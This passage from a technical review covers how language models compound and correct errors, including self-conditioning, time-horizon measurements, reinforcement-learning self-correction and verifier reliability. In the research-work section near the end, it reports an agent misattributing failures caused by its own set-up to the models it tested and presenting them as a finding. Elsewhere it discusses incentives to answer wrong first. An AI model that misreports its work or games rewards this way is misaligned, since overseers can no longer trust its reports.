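| 2 | coach, −31 | 57 | 67 | No |
| 3 | alone, 46 | 103 | 113 | Yes |

The third total, 113, is wrong only because the model started from 67; it added 46 correctly. If the researchers scored only totals, nearly every turn after the first slip would count as an error, and accuracy at turn 100 would show little more than whether the model had slipped at some point. They therefore measure step accuracy, which scores each update separately, starting from the model's previous total. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no wrong update so far.

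Neither measure rewards recovery. If the model noticed its error and answered 103 in the third turn, the total would be right, but going from 67 to 103 would be the wrong update for "alone". The run would also have already failed because of the earlier error. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that task accuracy doesn't account for self-correction.

The experiment tested Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model did 100 runs, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

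Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they did only one part of the task, either looking up words or adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running sum of numbers the user supplied, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, although the smaller ones could do each part.

### Rewriting the history

Step accuracy also fell as the runs went on. Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history is fully correct, any fall since the first turn comes from length. Any further fall as the share of wrong replies rises comes from the errors, because the length stays the same.

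Both effects appeared. The second is self-conditioning, a rise in a model's error rate caused by earlier errors in the text it is reading. It differs from snowballing in factual text, where new false claims support an earlier answer, because a wrong total gives the model no reason to get the next addition wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model is continuing a pattern, much as it copies the format of examples in a prompt, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake likely. The experiment shows the effect clearly but doesn't test this explanation.

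Self-conditioning begins only after a first mistake, so it can't explain the early fall in task accuracy. Qwen3-32B's first mistakes must have another cause, such as the growing context or the difficulty of carrying a total forward.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other researchers' records of failed AI agents (models that act through software over many steps). They judged that errors similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on a test of general assistant tasks, 33% on simulated shopping and 48% on household tasks described in text. These are rough estimates because the researchers looked for agents that kept repeating mistakes, and an agent may repeat a search simply because it has no better idea.

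### What reduced self-conditioning

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but errors in the history still affected them. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong replies in the history rose.

Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total in each turn and recompute the whole sum if necessary, but this helped little. Gemma 3 models that wrote out a chain of thought improved at first, but the checks used up their context and accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

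Deleting old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it was given only the most recent turns, and the shortest windows helped most. Old turns can be deleted in this task because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word, which isn't true of most tasks. Deletion also leaves existing errors in place, and a model given only the 67 is even less likely to detect that the total should have been 57.

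Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. Chain-of-thought prompting didn't remove it in Gemma 3. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh on each turn.

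The researchers also observed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. A model that recalculates the sum from the words in the conversation avoids its old errors without necessarily noticing them. But such a model should score badly on the paper's measure of step accuracy, because going from a wrong total to a correct one counts as a wrong update. So it is unclear how these models reached their answers, or how the researchers scored them. The result is good evidence that reasoning stops errors from spreading, but weaker evidence that it repairs them.

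Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues searched for the most words each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond about six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 in 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If any uncorrected error makes the sum wrong, GPT-5 left about one error uncorrected per 10,000 words. Only the final sum was scored, so GPT-5 may have made other errors and fixed them before answering.

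### An error that persists without spreading

A model can also carry an error forward without making new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps with reasoning mode off. At each step, the model had to increase a counter by one, process a short record and flag any code it had seen before. The counter was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Serval points out that this doesn't contradict the running-sum results, because adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding two digits.

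Serval then altered one of the model's own replies at about step 100, raising the counter by 10. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. Under the running-sum task's scoring, all the later updates were correct, even though the model never fixed the error. When Serval put the last correct value before each new message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

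In a harder version, Serval put irrelevant text before every message, and the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. It never went wrong when each message also came with a correct reminder, but filler text of the same length as the reminder didn't help. When a single reminder was given after the first error, only four of the 15 runs that received one recovered and stayed correct to the end. The reminders came from a program that knew the right count, so they are effectively oracle labels.

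Models hold on to early errors in conversation too. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as programming into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. The 15 models performed 39% worse on average than when they received everything at once. They tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early and then rely on it as more information arrived.

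*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to models misunderstanding what the user wants, rather than to a lack of ability. Training can largely remove the drop in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

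### Testing the compounding argument

The compounding formula assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. The running-sum results contradict the first two assumptions for models that answer without reasoning. Their error rate rises as a run gets longer, so a flawless run is less likely than the formula predicts from first-turn accuracy. Self-conditioning makes errors dependent on each other, though only in runs that already contain a mistake. The experiment can't test the third assumption, because a run with one wrong update counts as a failure. Testing for recovery requires tasks in which only the final result counts.

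METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements on such tasks. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and an AI agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that this measure includes any recovery the agent makes during a run. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at about an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks in use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities were still improving fast but getting harder to measure. Their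 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that systematic errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but that doubling times changed by less than 10%.

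This growth is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that compounding errors can't be fixed without a major redesign. The formula could still hold, since a low enough error rate can produce any horizon. A better test of the formula is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. This model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, and Ord took this as a sign that agents recovered poorly from mistakes.

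In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate after another researcher's analysis of the same kind of data. The revised curve gives the chance of completing a task of length *t* as

*S*(*t*) = exp(−ln 2 × (*t*/*T*)ᵏ),

where *T* is the 50% horizon and *k* determines how the failure rate changes. At *k* = 1 the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The percentages below follow from the formula.

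| Task length | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Recovery from errors could cause this, but so could a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in 2025.

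METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes its time horizon, and always failed on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times. Much of the failure evidently depends on the task, whereas the compounding formula treats failure as a matter of chance at each step.

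Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. The shape of the curve therefore reflects METR's choice of tasks as well as the way agents fail. Miranda proposes comparing the compounding formula with a model of recovery by fitting both to such curves, but this would have the same problem.

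### Rarer errors or better recovery

A model can reach a longer horizon by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them. Suppose it makes *s* serious mistakes per hour of human working time and repairs a share *r* of them. That leaves *s*(1 − *r*) unrepaired mistakes per hour, and under these assumptions its success rate depends only on that number. A model that repaired nothing could extend its horizon from 1 hour to 16 by making one-sixteenth as many mistakes per hour, or by making just as many and repairing 15 out of every 16. Ord reports that newer models have a lower failure rate throughout a task while *k* has barely changed, which fits either explanation.

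METR describes the typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent can hardly finish such a task without responding to things that go wrong, so success is some evidence that it can recover with external feedback, such as an error message. It doesn't show that the agent would notice a mistake that no test reveals. Rarer errors probably also contribute to success, since METR notes that agents often write code in one attempt where people work in several rounds.

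Records of individual runs are more informative than success rates. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR researchers read a sample of failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, an early reasoning model. Repeating a failed action was the main problem in 12 of GPT-4's 31 failed runs, but in only 2 of o1's 32. This suggests that o1 recovers better from errors, though its failures came from harder tasks. It also gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The researchers also found that agents still had trouble in environments without clear feedback.

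Without such feedback, an early error can go unnoticed until the end. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse a faulty table or a wrong diagnosis as if it were correct, and reach results that are consistent with one another but false. Agents also tend to fix individual steps without rechecking the assumptions behind them.

Recent models still have trouble with long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes with several dependent stages. On one of its tasks, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score with a few stages, but the score fell much less when the model worked through Codex CLI, a coding tool. Coding tools let a model run its code and see the result, so feedback may explain the difference. It can't be the whole explanation, because the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also fell to about a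 fifth when it worked through a similar tool, Claude Code.

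## Models trained to revise while they reason

Prompting can only elicit the kinds of revision a model can already do. Researchers have also tried to train models to revise, either by showing them examples of corrections or by rewarding right answers. Rewards have worked better, but they also produce a lot of text that reads like checking and doesn't change the answer.

### Why copying corrections fell short

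Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied Google models that get two attempts at each problem. The model solves the problem, reads a message that there might be an error in its solution, and writes the solution again. The message is the same whether the first solution is right or wrong, so this is intrinsic self-correction. The researchers used the correct answers in training but did not give the model access to them during testing.

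The obvious method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts. Kumar and colleagues collected examples from Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. One set contained the model's successful corrections of wrong solutions, and another paired wrong solutions with right solutions to the same problems. They also tried adding examples in which both solutions were right. The table gives results on 500 test problems, with spoiling and repair rates calculated from the paper's figures. The last row shows their own method, SCoRe.

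| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| Model's own corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| Same, plus pairs of right solutions | 53.6% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Matched pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| Same, plus pairs of right solutions | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
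| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

When every training example was one of the model's own corrections, the model continued to change a third of its correct answers to incorrect ones. Adding pairs in which both solutions were correct taught it to keep its answers, and in one case it stopped correcting anything. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

The examples also go out of date as the model changes. During training on matched pairs, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of solutions its original version had written, but worse at correcting its current solutions. Wu and colleagues' small models had a similar problem with inserted and natural errors.

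### A reward for improvement

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated examples by training the model on its own current attempts. But it doesn't prevent collapse, because a model can score just as well on the training problems without learning to revise, by writing the best first answer it can and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved, but the second improved no more than the first.

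SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the reward depends on the second attempt, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can then hardly raise its score except by revising. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, *r*₁ and *r*₂, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second attempt also earns a bonus of

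α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. Two right answers earn 2 in total, a repair earns 1 + α, and a spoiled answer earns 1 − α.

With α above 1, correcting a wrong first answer earns more reward than answering correctly both times, so in principle the model could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. Second-attempt accuracy was 64.4% with the bonus and 62.6% without it.

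In one problem, *n* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model has to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7. On its first attempt, the trained model multiplied 4, 6 and 8 to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On its second, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. This gave a product of 24 and the correct remainder, 3.

The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points on MATH is the difference between the untrained model, which lost 11.2 points on its second attempt, and the trained model, which gained 4.4. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Out of 500 problems, the untrained model corrected 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 correct ones, while the trained model corrected 29 and spoiled 7. On programming problems, where Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, training nearly doubled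 the share of problems the model corrected, from 7.9% to 15.2%. The trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

SCoRe's results also counter Huang and colleagues' objection that extra calls are better used for voting. With 32 solutions per problem, majority voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 solutions, revising each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained only a single round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

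### Corrections in the earliest training

Examples of corrections may work better if a model sees them from the start of training. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on word problems generated by a program. This let the researchers insert wrong steps and follow each one with a correction known to be right. These models solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. Even when about half of the steps in the training data had an inserted error, the models still did better and rarely made errors of their own.

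Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on flawless solutions and, by adjusting a small number of its parameters, taught it to detect its own mistakes with over 99% accuracy. Training it on corrections in the same way didn't significantly improve its answers, but retraining all its parameters did, given enough examples.

This is good evidence that noticing and repairing errors are separate skills, at least in an artificial setting. In most of the mistakes in that setting, the model tries to calculate a quantity before it has the values it needs. Real mistakes vary more and are harder to imitate.

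### Rewarding only the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports visible rechecking in a model trained without a second attempt or a bonus. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1 and began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, or text predictor with no training as an assistant. For each question, the model generated 16 responses, and a program rewarded correct final answers and the required format. The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then made responses more likely if they scored above the average for their question. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

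During 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses became much longer, and DeepSeek counted five to seven times as many reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", as at the start of training. The use of "wait" was rare at first and rose sharply after step 8,000.

DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model discovered for itself. But the company doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, which makes the timing less clear.

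The paper's best-known example is an equation with nested square roots, where the model stops to write "That's an aha moment I can flag here." The algebra printed before this remark is correct, and the model then starts again with the same step.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH problems and found that it wrote such passages before any reinforcement learning. In one response, it wrote "awkward silence" and then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites another report of self-reflection at the start of training. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have amplified an existing behavior, which fits Tsui's finding that adding "Wait" is enough to make many ordinary models correct themselves.

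Liu and colleagues also question whether longer responses show better reasoning. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a wrong 8,000-token response gets an eighth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 1,000-token response. A model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong responses longer.

This bias can't easily explain all of the growth, because it favours shorter right answers, and those grew as steeply as wrong ones. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the average right response grew from about 620 characters to 5,000, and the average wrong one from about 1,000 to 8,200. Longer responses could also explain the rise in DeepSeek's count of reflective words, since a response eight times as long could contain five to seven times as many of them without using them more frequently.

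Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses per question from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. But a model may be more likely to reflect when an attempt is going badly, so reflection could help even if the responses that contain it are less accurate.

### Recovering from a disturbed chain of thought

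Inserting an error avoids this problem, because the researcher decides which attempts go wrong. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered a detail, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". Each model then continued from its own altered text as if it had written all of it. In another version, all the models continued from the same altered beginnings, written by a different model. The table shows how often five of them reached the right answer.

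| Model | GSM8K, undisturbed | GSM8K, own text altered | GSM8K, other model's text altered | MATH, undisturbed | MATH, own text altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

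DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost completely. The larger ordinary models also recovered often, some explicitly, with phrases like "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning models build on an ability that strong models already have. The two smallest models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, solved only about a tenth of the disturbed GSM8K problems.

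QwQ's result suggests that the trained habit of revising can be fragile. The model recovered well from errors in its own text but badly when the text began in another model's style. Silver and colleagues think the unfamiliar style kept QwQ from starting its usual self-questioning.

The comparison probably favours reasoning models somewhat. A hundred tokens can be most of an ordinary solution to a grade-school problem but only the start of a long chain of thought, and a model that has barely started can easily return to the question. Silver and colleagues also warn that their inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make themselves.

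Reasoning models do worse when the inserted text leads them off the subject. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of unhelpful thoughts: empty rambling, irrelevant thoughts, thoughts that subtly change the question, and thoughts that lead to a wrong answer. Models could identify most of them as unhelpful, but performance fell sharply when the researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' own reasoning. The models tended to continue the irrelevant thoughts. Larger models sometimes recovered less well than smaller ones from short irrelevant thoughts, even when told to re-evaluate their reasoning.

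Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, measured the effect of this kind of distraction on 15 open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut off a model's reasoning on one problem, added the beginning of its reasoning about a different problem, and let the model continue. The comparison below uses only problems that every model had solved in all eight undisturbed attempts, so the baseline for the recovery rates is close to 100%.

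| Model | Average score on maths tests | Recovered, maths | Recovered, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 77.4% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 46.8% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 43.0% |

Recovery averaged 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in programming across all the models tested. AM-Thinking-32B, the best model on the maths tests, was the second worst at recovering. The larger Qwen3 models in the table recovered less often than the smaller ones, but the two R1-Qwen models show no such trend, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

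Training seems to affect how well models recover from their errors. Li and Goyal found that smaller models trained on a larger model's reasoning inherited its weakness at recovering, even when they were trained only on its correct solutions. Reinforcement learning improved recovery after more training on the larger model's reasoning had stopped helping.

The text inserted in this test is sensible reasoning about the wrong problem. It contains no faulty step to fix, so a model recovers by returning to its own question. The results are most relevant to systems that mix text from several sources into one chain of thought.

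Li and Goyal also tried the reverse, giving models a correct but unfinished chain from a stronger model on problems those models could rarely solve. On the maths problems common to all the models in this test, none solved more than 9.2%. The best programming result was 47.3%, but most of the guiding text there already contained the answer. A weaker model therefore can't reliably finish a good partial chain.

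### How often reflection changes the answer

Models also keep reasoning after they reach an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what this extra reasoning adds, using 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They used a language model to mark every place where a chain reached a candidate final answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks to be correct. They call the text between consecutive candidate answers a reflection.

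More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another right one. Usually, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what useful checking would require.

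When training rewards only the final answer, confirming a correct answer five times earns as much reward as confirming it once. A model can also write "let me double-check" and then repeat the same calculation with the same result. The repetition is still a check if the result could have been different, but the text alone rarely shows whether it could have been.

The small share of useful reflections understates their value, though, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. Kang and colleagues' sample of 100 chains contained 426 candidate answers, or roughly 330 reflections after the first answer in each chain. If reflection corrected the final answer in three of those chains, fewer than 1% of reflections would be corrective, but accuracy would rise by three points. For a model whose first answers are right 80% of the time, that would correct 15% of its wrong answers.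 By the compounding formula, a gain of that size matters even more when one result feeds into the next.

The method also misses any repair made before the first candidate answer. If a model writes 398 for the pencil product, changes it to 408 and then gives 373, Kang and colleagues count a correct first answer and no correction. Most of DeepSeek-R1's recoveries from altered beginnings could be of this kind. The study is strong evidence that rechecking after the first candidate answer adds little, but it doesn't show how much models correct before that point.

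*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) examines that earlier stretch and concludes that self-correction in reasoning models "appears to be overstated". It classifies the first step of a chain by the answer the model gives from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the final answer was likely to be wrong too. Difficulty is an obvious confounder, since a hard problem makes both answers more likely to be wrong. The models also wrote about as much after a first step that led to the right answer as after one that led to a wrong answer, which again suggests that they don't adjust their effort to how much is needed.

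Kang and colleagues also tested the effect of reflection in training. They trained two small models on reasoning chains, varying the cutoff from the first candidate answer to the sixth while keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on chains with six candidates gave about 4 points more accuracy than training on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection for only 0.3.

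The researchers conclude that training on reflective examples improves a model's first answers but doesn't teach it to correct wrong ones. However, their experiment could hardly have shown that such training teaches correction, because every training chain ended in a right answer wherever they cut it. The examples therefore contained no wrong candidate answer to correct.

Kang and colleagues also tried stopping models early, once a few plausible answers had appeared. This reduced token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points, about as much as late reflection had added.

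### Corrections that the text doesn't mention

A model can also correct an error without writing anything that looks like checking. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, took correct solutions to maths word problems by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, changed one number, and had the same model continue. In the pencil problem, if the product were changed to 409, a model making a silent correction would write "408 − 35 = 373" on the next line. They read the responses by hand and separated recoveries that identified the error from those that did not mention it.

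Silent recovery is called unfaithful because the written argument no longer supports the answer. Open and silent recovery responded differently to the same changes. All three models recovered more often when the altered number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more open corrections and fewer silent ones, while the other two models mainly made more silent ones. Telling the models to notice and fix mistakes made open corrections more common in all three.

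Another experiment with GPT-4 varied where the error appeared. The model recovered most often when it could copy the correct number from earlier in the text. It recovered least often when the researchers had changed a calculated number in two places, which made the wrong value look consistent. Evidence of the error in the surrounding text affected silent recoveries much less than open ones.

Counting words like "wait" will miss some corrections and include many passages that correct nothing. When a model recovers silently, reaching the right answer without pointing out its error, the faulty step stays in the working, as in many of the *ProcessBench* solutions. This makes the working risky to reuse. These models are from 2023 and 2024 and were not trained in long reasoning, so newer models may differ in how often they correct errors openly rather than silently.

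### A mistake in research work

Most of these experiments use problems with a single right answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning a study or designing a chart, and grades their work by the standard it applies to its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met that standard. The result concerns the quality of finished work, so it doesn't show whether the models failed to notice flaws or couldn't fix them.

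*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an earlier round of the same tests, in which GPT-6 Astra built on its own mistake. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra noticed the missing answers, which were a form of external feedback, but it blamed the models it was testing instead of its own set-up and presented the failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

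## Verifiers and proof checkers

A model that checks its own work mostly confirms what it has already written. Many systems therefore add a verifier, a model or program that judges whether an answer or step is correct. The system keeps what the verifier accepts and tries again after a rejection. The benefit depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and whether it keeps accepting the same ones.

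### Scores, critiques and programs

The first well-known verifiers for language models produced only a score. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released the GSM8K problems and a model trained to predict whether a complete solution was right. A version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system returned the one with the highest score. A 6-billion-parameter model using this verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered without it.

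A score for the whole solution doesn't show where a mistake is, and it can reward a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a verifier to score each step, using about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. Tsui's hardest test set draws on the same data. Given 1,860 solutions to each problem in a set from MATH, the verifier picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a whole-solution scorer and 70% for majority voting.

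Fang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Graph of Verification* (2026) that step scorers need a lot of labelled data and can fall behind the models they check. A common alternative is to prompt a general model for a critique followed by a verdict. If the model reads a long argument in one pass, it tends to miss local flaws. Fang and colleagues therefore have it check one unit at a time, using only material that has already passed, and stop at the first error. The unit can be a single step in arithmetic, but in ordinary prose they use whole paragraphs, because it is often unclear which earlier statements a sentence relies on.

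A program can also be a verifier. Software tests check code by running it, and a proof checker such as Lean checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A persuasive style has no effect on these programs, but they can only check work written in a form they can process.

### What one check is worth

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before checking, *t* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Out of all answers, a share *at* is right and accepted, and a share (1 − *a*)*f* is wrong and accepted. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is right:

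*a*/(1 − *a*) × *t*/*f*.

The verifier's verdict multiplies the original odds by *t*/*f*, which follows from Bayes' rule. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a general theory of reliable problem-solving on this update.

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 answers right, and its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The verifier then accepts 540 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right. The odds that an answer is right rise from 1.5 before filtering to 4.5 among accepted answers. The verifier also rejects 340 answers, 60 of which were right.

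Rejecting more wrong answers usually helps more than accepting more right ones. If the verifier in this example accepted every right answer, reliability would rise only from 82% to 83%. If it instead accepted half as many wrong answers as it does now, reliability would rise to 90%.

A verifier's overall accuracy can be misleading. If 95% of answers are right, a verifier that accepts everything is correct 95% of the time, but its *t*/*f* is 1 and it adds nothing. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

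The formula applies when the verifier judges one answer per problem and rejected answers are left out. Many systems instead keep generating answers until the verifier accepts one, which can be less reliable. Suppose the model in the example always solves half of the problems and gets the other half right 20% of the time, which still averages 60%. If the system gives up after a rejection, 82% of accepted answers are right. If it retries until an answer is accepted, every problem gets an answer, but only 43% of those on the harder half are right, so the overall figure falls to 71%. The figure is higher when the system gives up because it drops many of the problems it would have got wrong.

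### Checks that repeat the same mistake

If the checks were independent, a few would be enough for many purposes. With checks that accept 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, passing three would multiply the odds that an output is correct by 27, raising the probability from 60% to 98%.

Checks by the same model are not independent when some errors are systematic, meaning that the model repeats them on most tries at the same input. Suppose that half of the wrong answers contain an error the verifier can't detect, so it accepts them 90% of the time, as often as right ones. It accepts the other wrong answers 10% of the time, so its average false acceptance rate is 50%. The table compares predictions based only on this average with the actual results when an answer has to pass every check.

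| Checks passed | Reliability predicted from the average | Actual reliability | Right answers still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 90% |
| 2 | 83% | 74.8% | 81% |
| 3 | 90% | 75.0% | 73% |
| 5 | 97% | 75.0% | 59% |

The first check removes most of the errors that the verifier can detect. Almost all the remaining answers are either right (60% of the original answers) or systematically wrong (20%). Further checks remove both at the same rate, so the ratio stays at three to one. These checks discard right answers without raising reliability above 75%.

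Aksu proves more generally that no number of verifiers using the same evidence can do better than the best single decision based on that evidence. Exceeding this limit requires new evidence, such as a calculation, a test result or a reviewer with different weaknesses.

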